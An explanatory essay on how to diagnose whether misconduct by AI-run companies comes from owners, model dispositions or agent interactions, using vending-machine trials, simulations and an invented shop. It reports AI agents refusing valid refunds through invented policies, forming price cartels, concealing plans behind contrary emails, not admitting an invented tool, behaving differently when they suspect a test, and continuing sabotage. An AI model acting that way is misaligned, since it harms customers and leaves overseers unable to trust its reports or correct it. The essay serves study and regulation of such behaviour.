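# Matching remedies to the cause of misconduct by an AI-run company

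## Who or what a remedy is meant to correct

An AI-run company is a business in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions about buying, pricing and dealing with customers, while people act only as owners or overseers. Like other companies, it can defraud its customers or collude with competitors to raise prices or divide a market, whether by agreement or by silently adapting to one another. It is harder to tell where the fault lies. The owner may have wanted the misconduct, the AI system may have a tendency towards it that the owner never sought, or several agents may have produced it together although each would have behaved acceptably alone.

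A remedy is any measure that a court, regulator, developer or owner takes after misconduct to compensate the victims, deter or prevent a repeat, or correct the cause. The three explanations for misconduct suggest different remedies: sanction the owner, retrain or withdraw the AI system, or restructure the organisation or the market. However, causes and remedies may not match this neatly.

### AI-run companies as they stand

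A model is a trained AI system, such as Anthropic's Claude. An agent is a model that someone has given a role, instructions, tools and memory so that it can act. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) compares the model to a copilot, which produces content on request, and the agent to an autopilot, which takes a goal, plans how to reach it and uses outside tools to carry out the plan with little supervision. Many agents can use the same model, including the agents of two competing shops.

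The best-documented AI-run businesses belong to Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that studies what AI agents do with real money. By August 2025 it had placed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people restocked the machines and handled refunds. Sales passed $14,000, but no agent made a meaningful profit. One sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. In these early trials the owner was usually the victim. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports losses of more than $1,000 after users persuaded agents to give stock away.

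AI-run shops followed in 2026. Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, and told it to run a retail business and manage its two human employees (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, while attendants greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, after first forgetting the policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Andon Labs gave a second agent, Mona, a lease, a budget and full operating authority over a Stockholm café (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026). In its first week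 of buying, Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove (relayed by Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026).

Accounts differ on how far the agents run these businesses. Fortune (2026) describes them as having no human decision-makers, only a lead agent that acts as chief executive over sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Slashdot's digest of press visits, includes a remark by Luna's clerk that he felt almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". It also includes a reporter's complaint that people still rubber-stamp Luna's decisions and that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. The dispute matters for assigning blame because, if a person approved the decision that did the harm, that person's conduct needs explaining too.

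Since September 2026 outsiders have been able to join a waiting list for Pion, Andon Labs' platform for running companies this way. The owner sets a general direction through a supervising agent, which passes tasks to the other agents, and the owner can step in at any level. The businesses already running on Pion still lose money, according to the Russian news item *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026). In November the startup Skyfall AI put a network of agents in charge of three small digital businesses it had bought, with a human owner who sets direction and approves the most important decisions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that one business has raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's is 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. The documented AI-run companies are small, and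 several belong to firms that want to observe how they fail. The clearest signs of cheating come from simulated markets, where Claude avoided paying refunds and took part in price cartels, according to the programme notes for a Latent Space interview with Andon Labs' founders.

### Who can change what

Different parties have power over what an AI-run company does at different points. The developer trains the model and supplies it. The owner, or a platform working for the owner, turns the model into agents. The agents run the company, while the owner sets its goals and takes its profits. The company then deals with customers and rivals in a market that has its own rules.

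| Party | What it can change | What it cannot change directly |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's trained dispositions; whether it goes on supplying the model | What each owner asks of the agents |
| Platform that hosts the agents | Their tools, their supervision, the default division of work | The model's training; the owner's aims |
| Owner | Instructions, the number and roles of agents, the choice of model, whether to trade at all | The model's training; the agents of rival firms |
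| Regulator or online marketplace | The rules on which companies compete and exchange information | Any model or any instruction, except by ordering someone else to alter it |

Retraining shows the division most clearly. Andon Labs saw collusion and deception in simulations from the model Claude Opus 4.6 onwards, but it could only report them because it could not change the model itself. Anthropic then changed its training for Opus 4.8, according to the launch post that *Andon Labs lance Pion* reproduces in French, and deception fell sharply. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors. Only the developer can retrain a model unless its weights (the numbers that training sets) are free to download, in which case anyone with the skill and computing power can. One of the vending agents ran on such a model,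 OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

The model and the agents are also part of the chain, but sanctions have little effect on them. An Andon Labs employee once caught an agent describing a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts. The employee threatened it with intense monitoring, replacement of its underlying model and permanent shutdown. The agent promised to stop using the tool but never admitted having invented it. Economists say a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on another's behalf, knows more than that party and has room for discretion. The usual answers are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues more generally that all three may fail with AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale that people cannot match.

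### One shop, three explanations

An invented case makes the explanations easier to compare. Larkfield is an online shop that sells kettles and toasters. It has one owner and three agents (a manager, a customer-service agent and a pricing agent), all running on the same model from an outside developer. In one quarter, the customer-service agent refuses 240 refunds, averaging $50 each, that buyers are clearly entitled to. That same quarter, the pricing agent agrees with the agents of three rival shops to sell a popular kettle at $46 instead of $40, and Larkfield sells 3,000 of them. Its customers lose $12,000 in refused refunds and $18,000 in overcharges.

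Suppose first that the owner told the manager agent to keep refunds below 1% of sales and to reach an informal agreement with the other shops. The cause of the misconduct is then owner instruction, which covers anything the owner ordered, rewarded or knowingly allowed. The term also applies if the owner gave no such order but read a weekly summary of refund refusals and let them continue.

Now suppose the agents were instructed to honour every valid refund and set prices independently, but did otherwise. That is agent misalignment, in which the model's trained dispositions produce misconduct that the owner did not seek. In a mild real example, the vending-machine agents gave discounts against explicit instructions, which Andon Labs attributes to their having been trained as helpful chatbots rather than shopkeepers. The owner noticed and complained because this disposition cost it money. A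 complaint is much less likely at Larkfield, where the owner profits from the agents' disposition.

In the remaining version, neither the orders nor any single agent looks bad. The customer-service agent sends each refund to the manager for approval, the manager sends it back for more evidence, and the claim expires on the way. Skyfall's agents fell into a similar loop over a website update. A growth agent assigned the job to an engineering agent, which returned it at once, and one of the two lacked the access to do it. The system eventually changed its own rules and now has a coordinating agent that settles such disputes. Misconduct can also arise this way between companies. Larkfield's pricing agent might write to its rivals about sharing a bulk order, and the exchange might gradually turn to prices, until the agents hold to an agreement that none of them set out to make. The refund loop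 and the price agreement are both multi-agent dynamics, in which the misconduct arises from the interaction between agents.

Real cases will often fall between these descriptions. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, and asks what implicit limits bind the agent. If Larkfield's owner wrote an instruction like that and nothing about refunds, the misconduct resulted partly from the pressure of the order and partly from how the model was disposed to respond. Plain error makes the cause even harder to identify. An agent that has lost the refund policy from its memory, as Luna lost its attendance policy, will refuse valid claims with no inclination to cheat anyone. Investigators can partly separate these causes with a counterfactual test, which re-runs a case with one suspected cause changed to see whether the misconduct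 disappears, but they need records and access.

### What a remedy is for

How much the uncertainty matters depends on what the remedy is supposed to achieve.

Buyers can be compensated without a diagnosis of what caused the misconduct. They lost $30,000 whether the cause was the owner, the model or the interaction, and the shop that took the money can return it. Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not the payer was at fault, would require the shop to do so. Someone must still estimate what the kettle would have cost without the collusion, but that depends on the market, not on anyone's motives. The cause matters only later, if the owner tries to recover the money from the developer.

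Deterrence works only on someone who responds to threats and could have acted differently. If the owner ordered the refusals, a penalty well above $30,000 changes the calculation that made them attractive. If the owner had already forbidden them, there is no order to withdraw, though the penalty may still lead the owner to monitor the agents more closely. How much that helps depends on whether monitoring would have revealed anything.

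Prevention stops the act from happening again, and may leave its source unchanged. When a prankster persuaded one vending agent to look for language-processing algorithms to license, the agent wrote to MIT, and a human reviewer at Andon Labs stopped the email without changing anything about the agent. Repair changes the source, which may be the instruction, the training or the way the agents divide their work, so it cannot begin until somebody knows what the source is. Prevention also depends on knowing the cause if it is to work everywhere the misconduct might recur, or to work without needless damage. Closing Larkfield would end Larkfield's own misconduct whatever the cause. But if the model is at fault, other shops that use it will go on refusing refunds, and if the fault lay in a loop between two agents, the closure would have destroyed a business over something that one new rule could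 have fixed.

### The claim that each remedy fits one cause

A stronger claim is that sanctions on owners correct only owner instruction, retraining corrects only agent misalignment, and restructuring corrects only multi-agent dynamics. Anthropic's researchers use similar reasoning on the company's Alignment Science Blog, where they argue that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway. Their distinction covers causes inside a single model, while the stronger claim extends it to owners and groups of agents. The claim is appealing because fining an owner doesn't change the model's training, and the owner's aims stay the same after the model is retrained.

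Choosing whom to correct is complicated because the parties influence one another. If Larkfield's owner is fined for refusals that came from the model, the owner cannot retrain it but can switch to another model, put a person in charge of refunds or complain to the developer. If enough owners leave, the developer has a commercial reason to retrain the model. A developer under pressure from regulators can also train its model to refuse orders to cheat, which addresses misconduct ordered by owners without any action against them. A marketplace that bans price messages between sellers gives every owner on it a reason to rewrite their agents' instructions.

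Some of these links have worked in practice. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal could counteract its eagerness to please customers, so an owner's instructions can offset a trained disposition, at least for a while. Anthropic changed the training of Opus 4.8 after findings from outside the company. Neither case involved a penalty, though. Andon Labs is also an unusual owner, because it exists to find and publish such faults and has worked with Anthropic since its first vending machine. The owner of a kettle shop has less to report, is less able to get a developer's attention, and was making money from the fault.

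A remedy can correct a cause that lies outside its target only if the target has some power over that cause and finds using it cheaper than paying the penalty. Larkfield's owner might meet both conditions on refunds, where changing the model or adding one human reviewer could be enough. The owner has less power over the kettle price. Larkfield can withdraw from the agreement, but three other shops have their own agents, and fining Larkfield doesn't change what those agents do next.

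## Testing which cause produced the misconduct

A regulator can choose a remedy for Larkfield without a full account of what went wrong, but it needs to know which change would have prevented the refused refunds or the price agreement, since a remedy works by forcing such a change. Counterfactual tests address this question directly, and they are far more practical with AI agents than with people. An investigator can come close to returning an agent to the start of the quarter with different orders and no memory of what happened, which is impossible with a human manager.

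The investigator needs the agent's instructions, notes, tools and incoming messages, along with the exact version of the model. The owner or the platform will hold most of these, but usually only the developer can keep an old model running. Agents behave differently from one run to the next even when nothing has changed, so the investigator has to run each version of the case many times and measure how often the misconduct occurs.

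### Three tests

The instructions are the easiest thing to change. At Larkfield, the investigator would replace the owner's orders with an order to pay every valid refund and set prices without consulting rivals, even where that lowers profit. The investigator would also have to change any rewards and threats. If the refusals to pay then stop, the original orders helped to produce them, and a remedy that makes the owner give better orders should work. If the refusals continue, better orders alone will not be enough.

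Neither result shows what the owner wanted or knew. An order to maximise profit may be careless, or it may be a way to get fraud without asking for it. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. People cheated more when they could hand a task to an AI agent, especially when they only had to set a general goal instead of spelling out the dishonest act. An instruction that does not mention fraud is therefore weak evidence that Larkfield's owner did not want it. Emails, and records of which reports the owner opened, are better evidence of what the owner wanted or knew.

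Investigators can test for agent misalignment by having a different model make the decisions while keeping the instructions, notes, tools and rivals the same. If the refusals stop, the original model's dispositions contributed, and retraining or replacing it should help. If they continue, the original model may still be a cause, because the replacement may share its disposition. Trying models from several developers reduces that risk.

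Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes a swap of this kind among coding agents. Researchers collected sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session just before the destructive act and let several models continue from there for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than an earlier model, Opus 4.8. In previous experiments, models tended to do worse when they continued their own sessions, because a session enters the sample only if the model misbehaved in it. To limit this bias, the researchers took starting points from several models and averaged the results. For the same reason, an investigator who replays only the weeks in which Larkfield's model cheated will exaggerate how much that model contributed to the misconduct.

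The starting point of the replay also matters. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic includes in its report, Mythos 5 never sabotaged safety research unprompted. When testers gave it a record in which the sabotage had already begun, it actively continued 14% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. A replay that starts after Larkfield's first improper refusal would measure the model's tendency to continue misconduct, which may be much stronger than its tendency to start it.

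The remaining test is to remove or replace the other agents. For the refunds, the investigator could let the customer-service agent decide claims without sending them to the manager. If valid claims then go through, the approval loop was at fault. Price-fixing is harder to test, because a shop with no rivals cannot form a cartel whatever its agent is disposed to do. The investigator could instead replace the rival agents with simple programs that price competitively and ignore messages. If Larkfield's agent still proposes a deal, the cause is its orders or its model. If it colludes only when another agent invites it, the interaction is part of the cause.

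Another option is to close the message channel but leave the rivals in place. According to *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, every model in a series of simulated auctions used the messaging channel to form cartels, although no prompt suggested it. Testing each agent alone would have missed this. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* gives an older example, the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, which arose from trading algorithms interacting at speed, although none was meant to cause it.

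### Mixed causes

Changing one thing at a time can give the wrong answer when there is more than one cause. Suppose the investigator suspects both the owner's profit instruction and the model. The same misconduct could fit three patterns:

| Instruction | Model | Only the model matters | It takes both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Misconduct | Misconduct | Misconduct |
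| Changed | Original | Misconduct | None | Misconduct |
| Original | Changed | None | None | Misconduct |
| Changed | Changed | None | None | None |

If either the instruction or the model is enough on its own to cause the misconduct, replacing only one of them won't stop it. Someone who ran only those two tests would conclude that neither was a cause, when in fact both need correcting. Only the last row reveals the mistake. If the misconduct requires both causes together, replacing either one stops it, so each test appears to have found the sole cause. A remedy aimed at the owner and a remedy aimed at the model would then both work, and the regulator could choose whichever is cheaper or quicker. This counts against the claim that each remedy fits only one cause.

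Anthropic has reported a disposition that could produce the "takes both" pattern. A later model, Mythos 5.1, complies more often than other recent Claude models when instructed to assert things it knows to be false. An owner's order to lie produces a lie only if the model complies, and a compliant model may do no harm until someone gives such an order.

When misconduct is measured as a rate rather than a yes or no, the shares attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%. Suppose Larkfield's agents refuse 60% of valid claims in the original case, 20% if the investigator changes either the instruction or the model, and 5% if both change. Changing the instruction alone removes two-thirds of the refusals, and so does changing the model alone, so the two shares total 133%. A court therefore can't attribute a fixed portion of the misconduct to the model, but it can ask how much each change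 would reduce refusals.

A factorial design runs every combination of the suspected causes. With two versions each of the instruction, the model and the surrounding agents, there are eight combinations. Twelve runs of each would take 96 simulated quarters, but every run contributes to every comparison. For example, 48 runs with the original model can be compared with 48 runs with a replacement. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, by Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, used a much larger design to study whether models manipulate users. It tested six models in six environments, with 45 variations of each environment, and scored 13,590 scenarios. Among other things, it varied the instruction, from an explicit ban on manipulation to explicit permission. It concluded that manipulation depends on the task, so a model that passes a test on refunds may still fix prices.

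### What the vending simulations show

Nobody has published a full factorial test of an AI-run company's misconduct. The closest evidence comes from simulated vending businesses.

The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes an experiment that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School ran with Andon Labs. They tested 20 commercially available models, each running a vending machine for a simulated year. Each agent began with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas, and had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and handle complaints. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market with three rivals they could email. The researchers asked the agents to maximise profit, without telling them to break rules or forbidding it.

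Agents refused refunds by passing off defects as normal product variation or by inventing company policies. In one shared market, three of them formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke down after one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war". Soltes concluded that the agents had acted deliberately to raise profits.

That conclusion is evidence against plain malfunction, but it doesn't show how much responsibility belongs to the owner and how much to the model. The experiment varied the model and the presence of rivals, but every agent had the same goal and instructions that didn't mention rules. Operating costs may have mattered too. Agents paid $2 a day plus a fee for the text they processed, so thinking cost money. Their reasoning logs show that some went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them,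 often without review. A real owner who charged agents for time spent on complaints would be rewarding neglect, whatever the written instructions were. Repeating the experiment without the fee would show how much it mattered.

Andon Labs' own benchmark, Vending-Bench 2, applies similar pressure. It simulates a year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs, so refusing a valid refund raises the score unless it reduces sales. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. According to Anthropic, Andon Labs told the agents that after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and that it would shut down the rest.

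Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs in which Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations run by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

The difference looks large, but it comes from only 24 runs, 13 of which produced a cartel. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, Fable 5 would account for nine or more of those 13 by chance 4.98% of the time (124,224 of the 2,496,144 ways to pick 13 runs out of 24). A split this uneven in the other direction is equally likely, so Fisher's exact test, the standard method for small counts like these, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same rates in twice as many runs would give about 0.01. The result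 suggests that the model matters, but the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points.

Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of its emails about coordination was more than twice as high, which implies at least twelve times as many messages about coordination. Part of the difference between the models may therefore be in how much they talk to rivals, which a limit on messages could reduce without retraining.

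### One record, three explanations

The Arena results fit all three accounts of misconduct. A lawyer acting against the owner would point out that Andon Labs told the agents to beat their rivals or be shut down and gave them no rule against collusion. Every agent received that instruction, so the comparison cannot show how they would have behaved without it.

The owner's lawyer would answer that GPT-5.5 had the same instruction but accepted no invitations. Fable 5 had also described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", yet later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs suspects that models learn bad behaviour when training rewards it, and then rationalize it. In an earlier comparison, Opus 4.7 paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested, while GPT-5.5 paid them all, which supports the view that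 models behave differently under the same pressure.

The developer's lawyer could argue that the market caused the misconduct. A cartel needs at least two members, and Fable 5 could form one only because Opus 4.8 was willing. Before proposing one agreement, Fable 5 reasoned that a price war was squeezing both sides. GPT-5.5's clean record may also be partly due to the models it competed against, since it took part in cartels in earlier Arena runs against Opus 4.7. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that by August 2026 its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was itself proposing a minimum price in the Arena, which it soon undercut.

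A ban on collusion, a different model or a closed message channel might each have prevented some of the cartels, so none of the three lawyers is clearly wrong. Only a factorial test would show how many cartels each remedy would have prevented.

The simulation itself also complicates the test, because Fable 5 often recognised that it was in one. It once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If that belief released it from its usual limits, it might misbehave less in a real shop. But a model that suspects a test may also behave better than it would unobserved. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down unethical actions, it seemed to act from fear of consequences rather than principle. Such restraint might disappear in a shop where nobody is watching.

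Replaying real records does not fully solve this. The UK AI Security Institute showed models pairs of records, one real and one a synthetic copy, and asked which was which. Mythos 5 chose correctly 84% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 78% of the time. In conference slides published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs acknowledges that models behave differently in simulation and proposes more realistic simulations or tests in the real world. An investigator can at least vary how realistic the test is. If a more realistic test changes the rate of misconduct, the original result is a poor guide to Larkfield.

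### Harmless instructions and rival agents

Vending-Bench does not separate the effects of instruction and interaction, but a simpler experiment varied both. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, saw each other's past prices and had no other way to communicate. All had instructions to maximise long-run profit, and none was encouraged to collude.

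The researchers ended the instruction in one of two ways. They either repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profitability, or encouraged exploration and added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both endings led to prices above the competitive level, which is where two firms would end up if each only chose its best response to the other's current price. The profit wording produced much higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. When asked, agents given that wording also knew that undercutting sells more, so the wording did not raise prices by withholding information.

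The mixed pairs are the most useful for diagnosis. An agent with the profit wording charged less when its rival had the undercutting wording than when both had the profit wording. Its price therefore depended on its rival's instruction as well as its own. If Larkfield's owner had written the profit wording in good faith, the harm to customers would have depended partly on what three other owners wrote.

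Fish and colleagues also found that agents with the profit wording more often wrote plans about avoiding price wars. To test whether these plans affected prices, the researchers reset past runs to an earlier round and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. Investigators could use the same method to check whether a damning line in an agent's log influenced what it did.

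Changing the instruction can also fail in unexpected ways. In theory, firms that care less about the future find collusion harder to sustain, because later retaliation matters less to them. The researchers therefore told agents that earlier profit was preferable to later profit. Average prices hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. One failed rewording does not rule out the instruction as a cause, so an investigator should try several.

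The problem persisted when the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. These agents could not send messages, so closing Larkfield's message channel might end the explicit agreement without bringing the kettle's price back to $40.

### Errors, bad records and outside manipulation

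Some misconduct fits none of the three explanations. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 priced a can of Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there after sales stopped, reasoning that this was "premium positioning". This was a mistake that lost the agent money, though from the outside it could pass for collusion.

Faulty records can have similar effects. An agent that runs a shop for months depends on notes and summaries because, as Anthropic found with its own office shop, the full history would exceed what the model could process at once. In Andon Labs' simulations, Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes. It did better with less reasoning, possibly because it then had to compress its memory less often. To test whether Larkfield's refund policy was left out of such a summary, the investigator can restore the policy and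 rerun the quarter with the same model and instruction.

Outsiders may also have misled the agent. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Someone who can trick the agent into sending money can probably also convince it of a false refund rule or a false story about what rivals charge. Removing suspicious messages from the replay would test for this.

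The hardest distinction is between a malfunction and scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the system's developer or user intends. The pursuit must be covert, so an agent that openly tells Larkfield's owner it is refusing valid refunds is misaligned but not scheming. Using more than 183,000 transcripts posted online, the researchers identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that involved scheming or related behaviour, such as lying to users or evading safeguards. The behaviour therefore occurs outside laboratory tests, though social media posts cannot show how common it is.

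A few checks can help distinguish malfunction from scheming at Larkfield. An agent that has lost the policy should make mistakes in both directions, paying some invalid claims as well as refusing valid ones. If nearly all the errors favour the shop, malfunction is less likely, although an agent that refuses whenever it is unsure would produce the same pattern. Restoring the policy should fix a malfunction. Concealment is stronger evidence of scheming, for instance if the agent tells the owner that it paid refunds when it did not. Another check is to vary how likely the agent thinks it is to be caught. This should not affect errors caused by a memory fault, whereas a scheming agent should behave better when it believes someone is checking.

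The agent's reasoning can help identify the cause, but its messages to others may not match that reasoning. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* relays a case in which Fable 5 refused by email to join a cartel while planning privately to match its rivals' higher prices. An investigator who had only the email would have recorded a refusal. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that reasoning logs can resemble evidence of *mens rea*, the criminal-law term for a guilty mind. But the logs are still text that a model produced, so an investigator should check that the reasoning affected the decision before relying on it.

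### Putting probabilities on the diagnosis

An investigator will rarely be certain of one cause, and should report how likely each explanation is. If the investigator begins by treating every cartel rate as equally plausible for each model, the 24 runs in the cartel comparison give a probability of about 98% that Fable 5's true rate is higher than Opus 4.8's. A p-value does not measure how likely an explanation is, so the p-value of 0.10 from the same runs does not mean there is a 10% chance that the two models are equally prone to collusion. The 98% probability is a reasonable basis for suspecting the model, but it does not show how much a different model would have helped.

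Larkfield's refunds show how the probabilities change as results come in. Suppose the investigator starts with the estimates in the first column below, then changes the instruction and finds that the refusals continue. Next, the investigator restores the original instruction and swaps the model, and the refusals stop. Assume that each explanation predicts the right result 90% of the time, except that a new model has an even chance of avoiding an error that misled the old one. Multiplying each estimate by the probability of the observed result, and rescaling so that the total is 100%, gives these rounded figures:

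| Explanation for the refusals | Before testing | After the instruction test | After the model swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| Model alone | 25% | 36% | 71% |
| Instruction and model together | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Either one is enough | 15% | 22% | 5% |
| Loop between the agents | 15% | 22% | 5% |
| Error, bad records or manipulation | 10% | 15% | 16% |

The starting estimates are judgements, and another investigator could choose different ones. Publishing them lets the owner and the developer dispute them. The price agreement needs its own estimates, because the same shop can refuse refunds for one reason and fix prices for another.

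The model is now the most likely cause of the refund problem, but an error or a corrupted record is also slightly more likely than before, since a new model might not be misled by the same bad note. Before asking the developer to retrain anything, the investigator should restore the refund policy in the original agent's memory and run the quarter again. This test takes little effort, and retraining would not restore a missing policy.

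## Sanctioning the owners

If changing the instructions had stopped Larkfield's refusals, the natural remedy would have been to penalize the owner who wrote them. An owner who withdraws such instructions loses only the profit they brought in, so the penalty only has to exceed that profit.

### How large the penalty must be

An owner who cares only about money compares the gain from cheating with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection. If cheating brings in $100,000 and investigators catch one cheat in five, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 to deter the owner. At the same odds, the $30,000 that Larkfield's customers lost in one quarter would require a penalty of more than $150,000. Confiscating the gain is far too weak, because an owner who keeps $100,000 four times out of five still gains $80,000 on average.

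*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) examines what courts can usefully order when machines cause harm. It describes a slightly different rule from economics, in which the penalty times the probability of detection equals the harm done rather than the gain. The difference matters for useful activities with harmful side effects. A delivery robot that sometimes dents a car should probably keep delivering, as long as its owner pays for the dents. In fraud and price-fixing, the harm is close to the gain because most of the gain is the customers' own money, but the harm is usually somewhat larger. Larkfield's buyers overpaid by $18,000, and the harm also includes the loss to people who went without a kettle because it cost $46, which was not a gain to anyone.

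The probability of detection is the hardest number to estimate, and AI agents could raise or lower it. Lemley and Casey point out that conspiracies often collapse because so many people know about them, and that firms relying on machines may need fewer people to commit a wrong and cover it up. Larkfield has no clerk who might call a regulator. But its agents make their deals in writing, and the logs are better evidence than most human cartels leave, provided the owner hasn't deleted them. If the chance of detection fell from 20% to 10%, the penalty for a $100,000 gain would have to double to $1 million.

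### Companies that cannot pay

A $500,000 penalty deters only if the company can pay it. Suppose the owner withdraws the profits as they arrive and leaves $50,000 in the company. Creditors normally cannot reach property shareholders hold outside the company, so $50,000 is the most the owner can lose. A 20% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $10,000, against a gain of $100,000. Raising the fine to $5 million would not change this. Even certain detection would not be enough, since the owner would still gain $50,000 after losing the $50,000 in the company.

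The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It weakens the incentive to be careful as well as honest, because someone who can lose only $50,000 has little reason to spend money preventing a much larger harm. AI-run companies are likely to be prone to it, since they can trade with few employees and little equipment. Lemley and Casey expected the people who deploy AI to become increasingly judgment-proof as it got easier to build, which would lead courts to turn to the manufacturers instead.

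One answer is to make the owner personally liable, so that a court can take a house or savings as well as the money in the company's bank account. The threat of prison can also deter owners who have neither. Personal liability suits a company with one owner who gives the orders. It is harder to justify for someone who holds 2% of the shares and has never seen the instructions given to its AI, and people may stop investing in honest companies if they risk losing everything they own.

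The company could instead post a bond, a sum that it deposits before trading and forfeits after misconduct. In the example, the bond would have to add at least $450,000 to the $50,000 the company already holds. Few small shops, honest or not, could raise that much. Better detection makes a bond more affordable. If investigators caught half of all cheats, a penalty just over $200,000 would be enough, and a bond of about $150,000 would cover the shortfall.

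Under compulsory insurance, the company pays a premium and an insurer pays the victims. Victims are compensated even if the company cannot pay, but the insurance deters misconduct only if the premium depends on how the company behaves. An insurer that knows which model a shop uses, and whether anyone checks the refunds it refuses, can charge careful owners less. Insurers also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance suits misconduct the owner did not seek better than fraud the owner ordered. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a congressional event in October considered mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, along the lines of the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance for nuclear accidents.

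### Penalties and orders for machines

Even when the owner can pay, an AI agent makes the decisions that the penalty is supposed to change. Lemley and Casey argue that the law of remedies mostly assumes a defendant who responds to it. Damages and fines assume the defendant dislikes losing money, and an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, assumes the defendant can understand and obey it. A machine responds to a penalty only if somebody has made it take the penalty into account in its decisions.

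A designer can discourage a machine from breaking the law in two ways. The designer can forbid the act outright, but must then foresee every case in which an exception would be sensible. More often, the designer will attach a penalty to the act, and the machine will break the law whenever the benefits outweigh the penalty. Lemley and Casey compare such a machine to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wants to know only what will happen to him if he breaks the law.

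The threat of a penalty therefore has to work through the owner, who must fear it enough to change the machine or have someone else change it. This can fail if the owner expects another firm to pay, does not foresee the harm, or runs a company whose departments pursue conflicting targets. An injunction also has to work through the owner. Lemley and Casey think the owner is its most likely target, but most owners lack the technical ability to modify the algorithm and may not have the right to. A court might only be able to tell them to ask the supplier for a change, or to stop using the machine until it complies.

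The court would also have to specify what it wanted, since American courts cannot simply order a defendant to obey the law. Lemley and Casey describe a drone that engineers were training to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, the engineers switched it off and carried it back in, so it learned to leave the circle. An order that Larkfield refuse fewer refunds could backfire similarly, because an agent could comply by leaving claims open indefinitely.

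Part of this argument, made in 2019, is now out of date. Lemley and Casey worried about translating legal language into code, but Larkfield's agents read English, so the owner could paste a court order into their instructions in a minute. The agents might not follow it, though, since Andon Labs' vending agents ignored their orders about discounts.

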